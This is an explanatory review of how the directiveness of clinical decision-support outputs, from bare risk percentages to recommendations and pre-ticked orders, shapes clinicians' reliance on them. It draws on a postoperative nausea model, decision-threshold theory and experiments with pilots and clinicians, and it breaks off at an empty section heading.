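# How the directiveness of clinical decision support shapes clinicians' reliance on it

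## What decision support shows a clinician, and what it leaves to judgement

Clinical decision support is software that gives a clinician patient-specific information or advice for a decision about care. Doctors and nurses might see a risk percentage in a patient's record, a warning about a prescription or a suggested test. Many of these outputs come from a clinical prediction model, which uses a few facts about a patient to estimate the probability that the patient has some condition now or will have some outcome later. Two hospitals can run the same model on the same patient and present the result differently, with one showing its staff "77%" and the other telling them to give three drugs. These outputs differ in directiveness, which is how far an output goes from describing a patient's risk towards telling the clinician what to do. Someone has to choose how directive the output will be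 after the model is built.

To build a model, researchers start with patients whose outcomes they already know and look for the findings, test results and medical history that best predict those outcomes. *Methodological standards for the development and evaluation of clinical prediction rules* (Cowley, Farewell and colleagues, 2019) describes logistic regression as the method for yes-or-no outcomes. It gives each predictor a weight, called a coefficient. For a new patient, the software multiplies each predictor's value by its coefficient, adds the products to a constant called the intercept, and converts the total into a probability between 0 and 1. Some models don't use a weighted sum. The Ottawa Ankle Rule, which helps emergency departments decide whether an injured ankle needs an X-ray, came from a procedure that repeatedly splits patients into smaller groups until each group holds only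 patients with the same outcome.

Clinicians can work out a short score by hand on a card, or software can calculate it automatically. *Framework for the impact analysis and implementation of Clinical Prediction Rules (CPRs)* (Wallace, Smith and colleagues, 2011) mentions a study of patients with suspected heart trouble in which the printed electrocardiogram automatically showed the probability of cardiac ischaemia (too little blood reaching the heart muscle) during some periods and only the standard header during others. *Evaluating the impact of prediction models* (Kappen, van Klei and colleagues, 2018) describes an electronic record at the University Medical Center Utrecht that calculated each surgical patient's risk of postoperative nausea and vomiting and kept it on the anaesthetist's screen throughout the operation.

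When software calculates risk automatically, every predictor has to come from the patient's record. The Utrecht patients were already under anaesthesia when the software calculated their risk, so nobody could ask them about motion sickness. The software estimated missing values from other data in the record. For example, staff recorded the operation only as free text, so the software used the surgical service, such as gynaecology or vascular surgery, to estimate whether the procedure was one that raises the risk. An anaesthetist who sees only the final percentage may not know that one of its inputs was an estimate.

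### Prediction rules and decision rules

Much of the vocabulary for directiveness comes from *Translating clinical research into clinical practice* (Reilly and Evans, 2006). As Cowley and colleagues summarise the distinction, an assistive prediction rule gives the clinician a probability without a recommendation, on the assumption that accurate predictions will lead to better decisions. A directive decision rule explicitly suggests a test or treatment alongside the score. Some studies call the first kind of output descriptive and the second prescriptive.

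Wallace and colleagues give the Wells score for deep vein thrombosis as their assistive example. It estimates how likely a patient is to have a clot in a deep vein, usually in the leg, and the clinician decides what to do. Their directive example is the Centor score for sore throat, where the total comes with advice on management, such as whether to prescribe an antibiotic. The difference lies more in how the scores are presented than in the scores themselves. A hospital could make the Wells score directive by attaching "order an ultrasound" to its upper range, or make the Centor score assistive by reporting only the probability of streptococcal infection.

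Kappen and colleagues define the directive format as a decision recommendation that "may or may not include the numerical probabilities". Whether the probability is included matters when comparing studies, because a clinician who sees "77%: give three antiemetics" can notice that the advice rests on a high risk and weigh it accordingly, but one who sees only "give three antiemetics" can't.

Any recommendation that depends on risk needs a decision threshold, the probability above which an action is expected to do more good than harm. Designers set this threshold in advance for a directive output, but an assistive output leaves it to the clinician, who may never express it as a number.

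In Reilly and Evans's hierarchy, which Cowley and colleagues reproduce, clinicians can be confident in a rule's predictions once it has predicted well in varied settings. Before it can serve as a decision rule, it also needs an impact analysis, a study of whether using the rule improves care. This extra requirement seems right, because a recommendation can fail even when the probability behind it is accurate. A recommended drug may work less well than its trials suggested. Device law makes a related distinction but uses its own definitions, so calling an output "directive" in this clinical sense does not determine its legal status.

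### One patient, six outputs

The Utrecht model is small enough to work through by hand. Kappen and colleagues give its coefficients, and the risk of nausea or vomiting after surgery is

probability = 1 / (1 + exp(−x)),

where

x = 0.12 − 0.017 × age in years + 0.36 (female) − 0.50 (current smoker) + 0.60 (history of postoperative nausea and vomiting, or of motion sickness) + 0.48 (abdominal or middle ear surgery) + 0.35 (inhalational anaesthesia) − 1.16 (outpatient surgery).

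Each term with a bracket counts only if the description fits the patient. For a 40-year-old non-smoking woman who was sick after an earlier operation and is having abdominal surgery under inhalational anaesthesia as an inpatient, x is 0.12 − 0.68 + 0.36 + 0.60 + 0.48 + 0.35 = 1.23. Since exp(−1.23) is about 0.29, her risk is 1/(1 + 0.29), or about 77%. If she were going home the same day, x would fall to 0.07 and her risk to about 52%.

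One test of the 77% prediction is calibration, the agreement between predicted probabilities and the rates at which the outcome occurs. If the model is well calibrated, about 77 of every 100 patients it puts at 77% should become sick. In Utrecht the calibration slope was 1.00, meaning that the predictions were neither too extreme nor too bunched together, though a good slope does not rule out predictions that are all somewhat too low or too high. The model was weaker at distinguishing patients who became sick from those who did not. Its C-statistic was 0.68, so in a random pair with one patient from each group, the patient who became sick had the higher predicted risk about 68% of the time, compared with 50% by chance.

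The table shows this patient's result in six forms, from the least directive to the most. The wording and the 60% cut-off are illustrative.

| Form | What appears on the screen | What the anaesthetist must still decide |
|---|---|---|
| Probability | "Risk of nausea and vomiting: 77%" | Whether 77% is high enough to act on, how many drugs to give, and which |
| Risk category | "High risk" | As above, without knowing how far into the band she falls |
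| Flag | A warning symbol, which appears only at 60% or more | What the warning calls for, and whether patients without one need anything |
| List of options | "Consider propofol anaesthesia, dexamethasone, droperidol, ondansetron" | Which options to take, and how many |
| Single recommendation | "Give three antiemetics" | Whether the advice suits her, and which three |
| Pre-selected order | Three drugs already ticked on the order form, with doses | Whether to untick any of them |

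The rows are ordered by how much of the decision the output settles, not by how strongly it influences clinicians. A prominent flag could well influence them more than an unobtrusive list of options. The pre-selected order in the last row also changes what happens when the anaesthetist pays no attention. If she ignores a recommendation, it doesn't lead to the patient getting any drug, but if she signs a pre-selected order without reading it, the patient gets three drugs.

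The formula gives a risk of 77% but does not convert it into a recommendation such as "three antiemetics". OpenAnesthesia's *Postoperative nausea and vomiting in adults* recommends at least two antiemetics for patients with one or two risk factors and notes that three or four may be beneficial for those with more. This patient is female, does not smoke and has a relevant history, so she has three of the four factors in a simpler nausea rule that Cowley and colleagues reproduce (the fourth is opioid use after the operation). A clinician could therefore reach "three" by counting risk factors, without the Utrecht formula. A hospital that wants to match drugs to percentages has to write that conversion itself, and reasonable people could write it differently.

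Real protocols can also mix the forms, giving clinicians a single instruction for some patients and a choice for others. *Pathophysiology and risk factors for postoperative nausea and vomiting* describes a hospital algorithm that sorted 428 adult inpatients into three risk groups. Low-risk patients received no preventive drug. For medium-risk patients, the anaesthetist could choose either an inhaled anaesthetic with droperidol or intravenous propofol without droperidol. High-risk patients received intravenous anaesthesia with both dexamethasone and droperidol.

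Choosing the cut-offs involves values as well as statistics. After a trial that showed only the percentage, the Utrecht group added a recommendation to the same model. In *Impact of adding therapeutic recommendations to risk assessments from a prediction model*, Kappen, Vergouwe and colleagues (2015) concluded that a hospital aiming to abolish postoperative nausea would have to accept more liberal use of antiemetics and lower the thresholds for its recommendations. Setting a threshold means judging how many unneeded doses are worth giving to prevent one patient from being sick. Anaesthetists who see only a percentage each make that judgement at the bedside, probably without noticing, whereas whoever sets the threshold for a recommendation makes it for all of them.

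Every form of decision support leaves much to the clinician's judgement. The Utrecht model does not include expected opioid use, which also affects the risk, or weigh the harms of treatment. Kappen and colleagues report that anaesthetists took both into account, including the chance that a particular antiemetic would disturb a patient's heart rhythm or raise her blood sugar. If this patient has poorly controlled diabetes, a ticked box for dexamethasone may be the wrong order even though 77% is still the formula's correct output.

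A risk score also does not measure how much a treatment will help. Replacing the inhaled anaesthetic with propofol in the formula lowers her predicted risk from 77% to about 71%. The coefficient describes how patients under the two kinds of anaesthesia differed after adjustment for the other predictors, and anaesthetists may have had reasons for choosing propofol, so the six points may not be the benefit of switching. Cowley and colleagues insist on studies with a control group, such as randomised trials, for rules that predict whether a treatment will work. Newer machine-learning models that display the factors behind each prediction can be misread in a similar way. In one nausea model that *Explainable artificial intelligence in anesthesiology prediction models* discusses, dexamethasone use strongly lowered the predicted risk. A patient on dexamethasone may then show a low risk partly because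 of the drug, so it would be a mistake for an anaesthetist to withhold it because the predicted risk is low.

Some recent tools give several kinds of output. *GPT-4o–Powered Preanesthetic AI* describes a system, built on OpenAI's GPT-4o language model, that predicts nausea risk and suggests an anaesthesia plan. Its developers say the plans still need separate validation. Evidence that such a tool predicts well does not show that its advice is sound.

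### Reliance and agreement

Reliance is the extent to which the output changes what the clinician decides. It is often confused with agreement, which is much easier to count. Suppose that 100 anaesthetists see this patient's record with the recommendation to give three drugs, and 80 of them do, so agreement is 80%. If 75 of a comparable 100 would have given three drugs without the software, the recommendation raised the total by only five. If 20 would have, it raised the total by 60. Agreement is the same in both cases, so telling them apart requires knowing what clinicians do when they don't see the output. Even that comparison shows only the net change, since some anaesthetists may move towards the advice while others, irritated by it, move away.

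In the Utrecht trial, anaesthetists in the comparison group also acted in line with the model's percentages, without ever seeing them, by giving more preventive drugs to patients at higher predicted risk. Kappen and colleagues could not tell whether this was due to ordinary clinical skill, a reaction to being in a study, or ideas picked up from colleagues who did see the percentages. They would now consider observing all the anaesthetists' usual practice before such a trial begins.

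A clinician can hardly be said to agree or comply with an assistive output, because a figure such as 77% is not advice. An anaesthetist who would have given one drug but gives two after seeing the figure has relied on it, whatever a guideline would have recommended. She cannot override it, because an override is a recorded decision to dismiss or act against an alert or recommendation, and a percentage shown alone leaves no such record.

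Asking clinicians does not solve the problem. Kappen, van Loon and colleagues (2015) interviewed eight of the Utrecht anaesthetists for *Barriers and facilitators perceived by physicians when using prediction models in practice*. Those who had seen the percentages said they used them but could not explain how. One resident said of judging a patient's risk that "in my mind, I am not actually calculating the risk". This group expected to follow a recommendation in most cases if the software added one. Interviewees who had not seen the percentages thought that a recommendation would add little and that the risk figure would serve mainly as a reminder. Eight interviews can't show which group was right, and people's expectations are weak evidence of what they will do. The remark about reminders is still useful, because a reminder and a figure that clinicians rely on should affect treatment differently.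 A percentage that works only as a reminder could lead an anaesthetist to give more drugs to every patient, including one with a 15% risk, whereas reliance on the figure itself should widen the gap between her treatment of that patient and of one with a 77% risk.

Over-reliance is following the output when it is wrong, and under-reliance is rejecting it when it is right. A recommendation is fairly easy to judge, at least in principle, by whether dexamethasone was a sensible choice for this patient. A probability is harder to judge. If she wakes up feeling well, that does not show the 77% was wrong, because about 23 in every 100 such patients should. But a clinician could catch an error caused by a false input. If the software had filled in her history with an estimate, and she had never been sick after surgery or in a car, her risk would be about 65%, and an anaesthetist who had spoken to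 her beforehand would have grounds to lower the figure.

Automation bias is the tendency to over-rely on automated suggestions. A clinician may follow wrong advice, as when an anaesthetist signs a pre-ticked order for dexamethasone for a patient whose diabetes makes it a poor choice. A clinician may also fail to act because no prompt appeared. Suppose a patient has a 58% predicted risk of postoperative nausea and vomiting and will need large doses of opioids after the operation. A system that flags patients only from 60% shows nothing, and an anaesthetist who has come to treat the absence of a flag as reassurance gives no preventive drug. A display that gives every patient's percentage would have shown the anaesthetist the 58% risk.

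## Why the form of the output should matter in theory

### The decision threshold

A risk of 77% does not settle whether to treat a patient until someone compares it with a decision threshold. The usual way to calculate one comes from Pauker and Kassirer (1975), who wanted a rule for treating patients whose diagnosis is still uncertain after all the appropriate tests. Djulbegovic, Hozo and colleagues (2018), in *The threshold model revisited*, set out the derivation. Suppose a patient has a disease with probability p. Benefit is how much better off a patient with the disease is with treatment than without it. Harm is how much worse off a patient without the disease is with treatment than without it. Over many such patients, treatment gains p × benefit per patient on average and costs (1 − p) × harm. At the threshold the gain equals the cost:

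p × benefit = (1 − p) × harm.

Solving for p gives

threshold = harm / (harm + benefit).

If the benefit is nine times the harm, the threshold is 10%, and if they are equal it is 50%.

A nausea score predicts a future event, so "has the disease" has to mean "would be sick without treatment". Suppose a drug prevents a quarter of episodes, and its side-effects are on average a tenth as bad as an episode (both figures are invented). Measured in episodes, treatment leaves a patient who would not have been sick 0.10 worse off, and one who would have been sick 0.25 − 0.10 = 0.15 better off, since both risk the side-effects. The threshold for treatment is therefore 0.10 / (0.10 + 0.15), or 40%.

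When the predicted outcome is the one that treatment prevents, Djulbegovic and colleagues divide the harm by the share of events that treatment prevents. That gives 0.10 / 0.25, which is also 40%. Sinclair, Cook and colleagues start from the largest number of patients one would be willing to treat to prevent one event. That number is ten in this example, and their formula gives 40% again.

A trial can measure how many episodes a drug prevents, but it can't establish that the drug's side-effects are a tenth as bad as being sick. Djulbegovic and colleagues therefore add a weight for how much the patient minds the harms of treatment. The threshold is 20% for a patient who minds the side-effects half as much and 80% for one who minds them twice as much, so at a 30% risk the first should take the drug and the second should refuse it.

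A hospital that programs its software to recommend an antiemetic at a risk of 40% or higher applies the same weighting to both of these patients. An anaesthetist who sees "30%" can ask each patient what she would prefer. The anaesthetist can also ask after seeing a recommendation, but must first notice that it already assumes a preference.

Clinicians left to set their own treatment thresholds will set different ones. Boland and Lehmann (2010), in *A new method for determining physician decision thresholds using empiric, uncertain recommendations*, asked 58 glaucoma specialists to review 50 invented patients with raised eye pressure, which can lead to glaucoma, and to rate how likely they would be to recommend treatment. The researchers had calculated each patient's five-year risk of glaucoma but did not show it. They used the ratings to estimate the risk at which each specialist was equally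 likely to recommend treatment or not. The most common thresholds lay between 10% and 20%, but the average across the 56 specialists in the analysis was 23%. The specialists ranged from those who would have treated almost every patient to those who would have treated almost none. Three never recommended treatment, so the researchers had to assign them a high threshold somewhat arbitrarily.

The cases did not include the patients' preferences, so the variation came from the specialists. Some of it may reflect misjudged risk rather than different values, since none of the specialists saw the calculated percentages. Showing the probability could reduce that part, but the rest would remain unless the specialists also adopted a common threshold.

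A single threshold is also too simple when a further test is available. *The threshold approach to clinical decision making* (1980), Pauker and Kassirer's later article, derives two thresholds. The clinician should withhold treatment below the lower threshold, order the test between the two, and treat without testing above the higher one. A clinician who knows roughly where the thresholds lie can separate these three groups of patients using a percentage, but not using a warning flag with one cut-off.

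### What a clinician can add to a probability

Consider a 66-year-old non-smoking woman who was sick after an earlier operation and is having day surgery on her shoulder under inhalational anaesthesia. The Utrecht formula puts her risk of nausea or vomiting at 30%. If the threshold for giving a preventive drug is 40%, a directive output would read "No preventive drug". But her anaesthetist expects her to need large doses of opioids, a factor the formula leaves out.

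The anaesthetist can adjust the figure using odds, which are the probability that something happens divided by the probability that it doesn't. The odds here are 0.30 / 0.70, or about 0.43. If heavy opioid use doubles them (again an invented figure), they rise to about 0.86, which converts back to a probability of 0.86 / 1.86, or about 46%. The patient is now above the threshold and should have the drug. Pauker and Kassirer recommended their method partly as a framework for analysing "soft" clinical data, and an anaesthetist's expectation about pain relief seems a fair example.

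The same freedom lets her make a mistake. Suppose she notices the earlier episode of sickness instead, and thinks 30% looks low for someone with that history. The 30% already includes the history, which has a coefficient of 0.60 in the formula. Coefficients in logistic regression add on a logarithmic scale, so this one multiplies the odds by e^0.60, or 1.82 (its odds ratio). If she counts the history again, the odds go from 0.43 to 0.78 and the risk appears to be about 44%. She then gives the drug to a patient whose risk is really 30% and who, by the hospital's own weighting, is better off without it.

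Both adjustments start with a true and relevant fact about the patient, and both cross the threshold. The anaesthetist can tell the good adjustment from the bad one only if she knows what the model includes.

In the invented example, treating 100 patients whose risk is 46% prevents about 11.5 episodes of sickness and causes side-effects as bad as 10 episodes, a net gain of about 1.5. Treating 100 patients whose risk is 30% prevents only 7.5 episodes and causes the same side-effects, a net loss of 2.5. An anaesthetist who sometimes adjusts the percentage for a factor the model omitted, and sometimes for one it already counted, would have to catch more than 1.6 omitted factors for every double count before her adjustments did more good than harm. Whether clinicians manage this is an empirical question. Either mistake does fairly little harm here because both patients are close to the threshold,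 and a more harmful mistake would require a larger misjudgement.

An instruction not to treat also doesn't show how close the patient was to the threshold. At a predicted risk of 30%, any omitted factor that multiplies the odds by more than about 1.56 would justify the drug, whereas at 10% the factor would have to be more than 6. An anaesthetist who sees only "No preventive drug" can still override it because of the opioids, but she can't tell whether her patient's predicted risk is 10% or 30%.

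Listing the model's inputs beside the percentage should make double counting less likely but won't eliminate it, because a factor outside the model can overlap with one inside it. Patients often need more opioids after abdominal surgery than after minor procedures, so the formula's term for abdominal surgery may already include part of the effect of opioids. Doubling the odds for such a patient to account for opioids would count that part twice.

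### Status and command displays

Researchers who study pilots and control-room operators have long asked which parts of a task a machine should do. Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000), in *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation*, divide the work into acquiring information, analysing it, deciding on an action and carrying it out. Designers can automate each stage to a low or high level. Software that collects a patient's age and smoking history from the record automates the first stage, and software that turns them into "77%" automates the second. The instruction "Give three antiemetics" automates much of the decision, and a pre-ticked order form starts to automate the action as well. A list of options automates the decision less than a single recommendation does.

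In these terms, a more directive output moves the software from analysis to decision-making. Parasuraman and colleagues warn that automation changes what people do rather than simply replacing part of it. An anaesthetist who no longer has to work out the treatment may look less closely at the patient and miss signs that the recommendation is wrong.

*Supporting decision making and action selection under time pressure and uncertainty* (Sarter and Schroeder, 2001) reports an experiment with pilots that compared these two forms of support directly, using two displays for aircraft with ice on them. The status display showed whether the ice was on the wing or the tail and left the response to the pilot. The command display showed the recommended response. *Smart Icing Systems for Aircraft Icing Safety* (Bragg, Basar and colleagues, 2002) describes the set-up in more detail. Sarter and Schroeder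 randomly assigned 27 commercial pilots to the status display, the command display or neither, with nine in each group. Each pilot flew 20 approaches in a moving simulator that reproduced the shaking that ice can cause. Eight approaches had ice on the wing, eight had ice on the tail and four had no ice. The displays were right 70% of the time.

When the information was accurate, pilots with either display handled the ice better than pilots with no display. When it was inaccurate, both groups did worse than pilots with no display, and the harm was particularly large with the command display and in unfamiliar icing conditions. Bragg and colleagues report stall rates of 30% without an aid, 18% with accurate information and 89% with inaccurate information. These figures do not separate the two displays, so it is unclear from them how much status and command differed.

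The stall rates imply that such an aid would have to be right roughly 83% of the time to do as well as no aid. At 70% accuracy, pilots would stall in about 39% of encounters (0.7 × 18 + 0.3 × 89), which is worse than with no aid. This assumes that pilots would react to each message as they did in the experiment. But pilots who have learned to trust a more accurate aid may well check it less, which would make its remaining errors more dangerous.

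Sarter and Schroeder concluded that status displays may be preferable in high-risk work, which in their abstract includes medicine, unless the aid is perfectly reliable. Bragg and colleagues are more open to commands, and suggest that a command display may be better when a pilot has to respond at once, as in a stall, even at the risk of an occasional wrong action. They favour a status display when there is more time or when a wrong action would have very serious consequences. Choosing an antiemetic before the end of an operation usually allows more time than recovering from a stall, so by their reasoning a status display may suit that decision.

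However, the result may not carry over to risk scores. The status display showed a definite location for the ice, which could be wrong, whereas a 30% risk of nausea is not wrong just because the patient becomes sick. The display's closest clinical equivalent is a named diagnosis, such as "pneumonia", and comparing a diagnosis with an instruction does not directly test how clinicians respond to a probability. The experiment also had only nine pilots per group.

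Researchers also disagree about how well the general theory predicts behaviour in real workplaces. Jamieson and Skraaning agree with another automation researcher, Kaber, that models based on human information processing may not describe what operators do in complex systems. Wickens (2017), in *Automation Stages & Levels, 20 Years After*, defends a model in which a higher degree of automation improves performance when the automation works and worsens it when the automation fails. He argues that simplifying some parts of the model and elaborating others can meet some of Kaber's concerns. An operating theatre, with its monitors, colleagues and interruptions, is at least as complicated as the settings in this dispute. The pilots' results give reason to expect wrong recommendations to do more damage than wrong descriptions, but they are not strong evidence about how much more.

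### The effort of using a number

The main argument for directive outputs is that they reduce mental effort. Bragg and colleagues note that a command display saves the crew from having to work out what to do about a diagnosis. An anaesthetist given only a probability, such as 30%, has to work that out herself. To use the figure properly, she has to settle on a threshold for acting, ask or guess what the patient would prefer, think of relevant facts that the model omits, adjust the figure without counting anything twice, and then choose a drug. She may have to do this while watching the patient's blood pressure.

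Experienced clinicians, however, often recognise a patient as a familiar kind of case and do what usually works, without comparing options one by one. Boland and Lehmann cite research in which physicians estimated individual patients' risks inaccurately, did not use thresholds when making decisions, and stated thresholds that did not match the ones they acted on. In *A Convenient Framework for Health and Medical Decision-Making Processes*, a commentary on Pauker and Kassirer's original article, Gouvernet, Fieschi and Giorgi (1999) similarly write that people have a poor grasp of probabilities and difficulty measuring how much an outcome matters to them. On this view, a clinician may read a percentage and still do what she was already going to do. The Utrecht anaesthetists who said they used the percentages but couldn't explain how would fit this account, although they would also fit others.

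A recommendation such as "Give three antiemetics" is easier to use because the clinician doesn't have to convert it into an action. This should matter most when she is busy or has no settled habit for the kind of patient in front of her.

Two things weaken the argument. Clinicians who are bad at putting a number on risk may still be good at sensing whether a patient's risk is high enough to treat, and Boland and Lehmann see reason to believe that they are. If so, their intuitive decisions may already reflect much of what the number would add. The effort of working out a treatment may also be useful, since it gives an anaesthetist more opportunity to notice, for example, that the patient has diabetes.

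A hospital can also reduce the effort without issuing an instruction. It could display "Risk 30%; we usually treat above 40%", which supplies the threshold but still lets the anaesthetist see the risk and adjust it. This is slightly more directive than a percentage alone because it suggests a default, but she can see how far the patient is from the threshold and judge whether 40% is right in this case.

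### Value judgements in recommendations and descriptions

A recommendation depends on a threshold, which depends on how bad someone thinks the side-effects are. In *Owning Decisions*, Zeiser (2024) uses this kind of dependence on values to argue that decision support can make a decision less the clinician's own. Zeiser separates three meanings of responsibility. Accountability concerns who deserves blame or praise. Answerability concerns who can explain and justify a decision. Attributability concerns whose values the decision expresses, as when a careful doctor makes cautious diagnoses. If a clinician follows a recommendation that rests on values she has neither seen nor endorsed, the decision is less attributable to her, even if the recommendation was good and she would accept the blame if it went wrong.

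One of Zeiser's examples is software for breast cancer that learns from doctors' past decisions. It scores each treatment by how likely doctors would be to choose it for a patient with a given profile, and a clinician can read the scores as recommendations. But the scores don't show why the earlier doctors chose as they did. Those doctors may have cared more about survival than about the burden of treatment, or the reverse.

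Zeiser argues that assistive outputs also involve value judgements, even though they describe rather than recommend. If software classifies a mole as potentially cancerous, the clinician and patient can still choose to remove it, watch it or leave it alone. But developers have already decided what to predict, which data to collect and whether the output should meet some standard of fairness. Commercial programs that classified faces by gender made the most errors on darker-skinned women, largely because their training data were unrepresentative. Correcting this means deciding what a representative set of faces would be, which is partly a political question.

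The nausea score raises the same issue on a smaller scale. Its developers had to decide whether to count a brief spell of nausea as the same outcome as repeated vomiting. The Utrecht formula gives one probability for nausea or vomiting, so an anaesthetist who cares mainly about vomiting could treat too many patients if she reads that percentage as the risk of vomiting.

Zeiser is right about this, but the two forms still differ. A recommendation built on the Utrecht formula contains every value judgement in the formula and adds the choice of threshold. An assistive output leaves out only the choice of threshold, which is perhaps the judgement patients are most likely to have a view on.

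Zeiser suggests that designers could let clinicians inspect and endorse the software's values, or adjust them. A hospital could print the treatment threshold beside each recommendation, or let the anaesthetist move it after talking to the patient. The output would still be directive. An explanation of which inputs raised the predicted risk would not be enough, because it would not show why a risk of 45% is high enough to treat.

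It is less clear that a decision should always express the clinician's values. The glaucoma specialists had very different thresholds for identical patients, and a patient has little reason to want her treatment to depend on which specialist she sees. The argument is more persuasive when the values are the patient's. Zeiser treats the patient's autonomy as a separate concern, though one that may coincide with the clinician's agency in medicine. Zeiser also leaves open which decisions call for this kind of responsibility.

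### Predictions that data can test

If a directive output replaces clinicians' own treatment thresholds with the designer's, clinicians who see it should treat similar patients more alike. Their decisions should change most when their usual threshold is far from the designer's and the patient's risk lies between the two. Their decisions should also depend less on what patients say they want. Clinicians who see only a percentage should continue to differ from one another, and their treatment rates should rise with risk without a sudden jump at the designer's threshold.

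An experiment based on the odds calculations could use pairs of vignettes (written patient cases) that both show a 30% risk. One patient would have an important risk factor that the model omits, and the other would have an equally striking one that the model already includes. Clinicians who use the percentage well should treat only the first patient more often than they would based on the percentage alone. If they also treat the second more often, they are counting that patient's risk factor twice. Adding a list of the model's inputs should then reduce this error without much affecting decisions about the first patient.

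The pilots' results suggest that a correct recommendation will help at least as much as a correct probability, and that a wrong recommendation will do more harm than a misleading probability. To test this, researchers need to include some wrong outputs and, as in any study of reliance, a group that sees no output.

If the argument from effort is right, recommendations should have their greatest advantage over percentages when clinicians are hurried or interrupted. If clinicians with plenty of time ignore percentages just as often, effort is probably not the reason, and they may distrust the model or think it adds nothing to their own judgement. Data on treatment and outcomes cannot settle who should make the decision, but researchers could ask clinicians who have just followed a recommendation what threshold it used and whether they agree with that threshold.

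## Experiments that vary how the same prediction is presented

To isolate the effect of directiveness, researchers need to keep the patient and the prediction the same and change only how the prediction is presented. This is hard on a ward but fairly easy with vignettes, since hundreds of clinicians can read about the same patient and each be randomly assigned one form of the output.

### A recommendation or a flag

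Adam, Balagopalan and colleagues (2022), in *Mitigating the impact of biased artificial intelligence in emergency decision-making*, recruited 438 clinicians from hospitals in the United States and Canada, along with 516 non-experts. Each participant read eight summaries of calls to a fictitious crisis hotline, all about men in mental health emergencies, and chose whether to send medical help or call the police. Participants were told to call the police only if the man might turn violent. The researchers randomly varied whether a summary described the man as white or African-American, and whether it said he was Muslim or did not mention religion.

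One group decided without software, and the other four saw advice from GPT-2, already an old language model when the experiment ran in 2021. The researchers had trained one version to suggest calling the police more often for African-American and Muslim men, and another to treat all the men alike. Two groups used the biased version and two used the unbiased one. In each pair, one group read directive advice, such as "our model thinks you should call for police help". The other read an assistive message, "our model has flagged this call for risk of violence", and saw no flag when the model's output favoured medical help.

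The table shows the clinicians' odds ratios for calling the police, with 95% confidence intervals. A ratio of 1 means no effect.

| Group | Clinicians | Model suggested police | Man was African-American (compared with white) | Man was Muslim (compared with religion not mentioned) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No software | 102 | – | 0.84 (0.60–1.17) | 0.85 (0.60–1.20) |
| Recommendation, unbiased | 87 | 2.74 (1.76–4.25) | 0.72 (0.50–1.04) | 0.98 (0.67–1.44) |
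| Recommendation, biased | 90 | 2.82 (1.81–4.40) | 1.54 (1.06–2.25) | 1.49 (1.01–2.21) |
| Flag, unbiased | 80 | 1.57 (1.04–2.38) | 0.99 (0.69–1.41) | 1.01 (0.70–1.47) |
| Flag, biased | 79 | 0.87 (0.57–1.33) | 1.12 (0.76–1.65) | 0.79 (0.53–1.18) |

If 30% of clinicians would call the police about a man when the model does not suggest it, an odds ratio of 2.74 means that 54% would call when the model recommends it, and an odds ratio of 1.57 means that 40% would call when the model raises a flag.

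Without software, clinicians showed no sign of treating African-American or Muslim men differently. When given biased recommendations, both clinicians and non-experts called the police on both groups of men more often, with odds ratios of 1.55 and 1.72 among the non-experts. Neither clinicians nor non-experts showed a clear disparity when given biased flags. Adam and colleagues concluded that flags leave people enough freedom to correct a model's mistakes.

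The evidence that clinicians followed biased flags less than biased recommendations is strong, since 0.87 and 2.82 are far apart. The evidence that flags removed the racial disparity is weaker. The interval for African-American men in the biased-flag group extends to 1.65, so it includes the 1.54 found with recommendations, and a rough calculation from the two intervals suggests that chance could easily explain the difference. Chance is a less plausible explanation for the difference for Muslim men.

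Flags also seem to have weakened the influence of the unbiased model, from 2.74 to 1.57, although the difference falls a little short of statistical significance. If flags simply make people pay less attention to the software, they will reduce the influence of good advice as well as bad. Clinicians may have been more discerning, because they followed the unbiased flags to some extent but did not follow the biased ones. Adam and colleagues suggest that clinicians found the biased model unreasonable because it called for the police so often. The non-experts largely ignored both kinds of flag. It is hard to say how much good advice participants ignored, because the researchers measured disparities, not whether each decision was right.

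The two forms also differed in more than directiveness. When the model's output favoured medical help, the recommendation groups read an explicit suggestion to send it, but the flag groups saw no flag, which is a weaker signal. The odds ratios for following the model compare calls where its output favoured the police with calls where it didn't, so explicit advice to send medical help could have raised the odds ratios in the recommendation groups. The two forms would have matched more closely if the flag groups had seen "no risk of violence found" on calls without a flag.

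The decision is only partly medical. Adam and colleagues compare it to deciding whether to restrain a violent patient, but most clinicians have probably never had to choose between an ambulance and the police for a stranger on the phone. The summaries also stated the man's race explicitly, which may have made participants guard against their own prejudices. A video can convey race less conspicuously. *Physician clinical decision modification and bias assessment in a randomized controlled trial* showed 50 physicians a video of a patient with chest pain who was either a white man or a Black woman, but all the physicians got the same form of AI advice.

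### Adding a recommendation under time pressure

If directive outputs work by saving effort, they should be most useful to clinicians in a hurry. Mastrianni, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *To Recommend or Not to Recommend*, tested 35 clinicians on 12 vignettes based on injured children at an American hospital, chosen because the need for a blood transfusion or for neurosurgery was borderline. For each vignette, clinicians listened to a report lasting about 90 seconds and had to decide on both treatments no later than 30 seconds after it ended.

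Each clinician had no support in three of the cases. In another three, a display summarised the findings during the report and highlighted the abnormal ones. In the remaining six, the same display added a risk prediction and a recommendation for each treatment after the report ended. The researchers simulated the software and deliberately made a quarter of the recommendations wrong.

The odds of a correct decision were 1.80 times as high with information and recommendations as with no support (95% confidence interval 1.21 to 2.70). With information alone they were 1.26 times as high (0.79 to 1.98), a difference that could be due to chance. The odds were 1.44 times as high with information and recommendations as with information alone (0.96 to 2.14), but this difference was not statistically significant. The display with recommendations also added a risk prediction, so even a clear difference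 would not have shown whether the recommendations or the prediction helped. Neither display made clinicians detectably faster or slower.

The timing of the answers is another reason to doubt the apparent benefit of recommendations. The two displays were identical until the report ended, yet among final answers given before then, 64% were right in the cases with recommendations and 55% in the cases with information alone. The recommendations had not yet appeared, so they can't have improved those answers. Some of the gap may come from how the answers were sorted, because answers that clinicians corrected after seeing a recommendation no longer counted as early. But only 16 of 408 decisions changed from wrong to right in that way. Part of the apparent benefit is therefore probably due to chance or some other difference between the conditions.

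The same data show why agreement is a poor measure of reliance. Clinicians saw a correct recommendation before moving on in 203 decisions, and their final answer matched it in 132. In 88 of those 132, they had already chosen the right answer before they saw the recommendation. When a correct recommendation contradicted their initial answer, they switched to it in 15 of 66 cases. When an incorrect recommendation contradicted their correct initial answer, they switched to it in 2 of 31. Under-reliance was the more common error, perhaps because most clinicians had made up their minds before they saw the advice.

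Clinicians also disagreed about whether they wanted recommendations. Eighteen said they had considered them and twelve said they had ignored them. One emergency physician found a contrary recommendation useful even when it was wrong, because it made them stop and think, while a surgeon found such disagreement "discomfiting". In interviews before the experiment, a physician complained that a label of medium risk was unclear, asking "is it recommended, or is it not?"

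### One treatment, several options, or treatments to avoid

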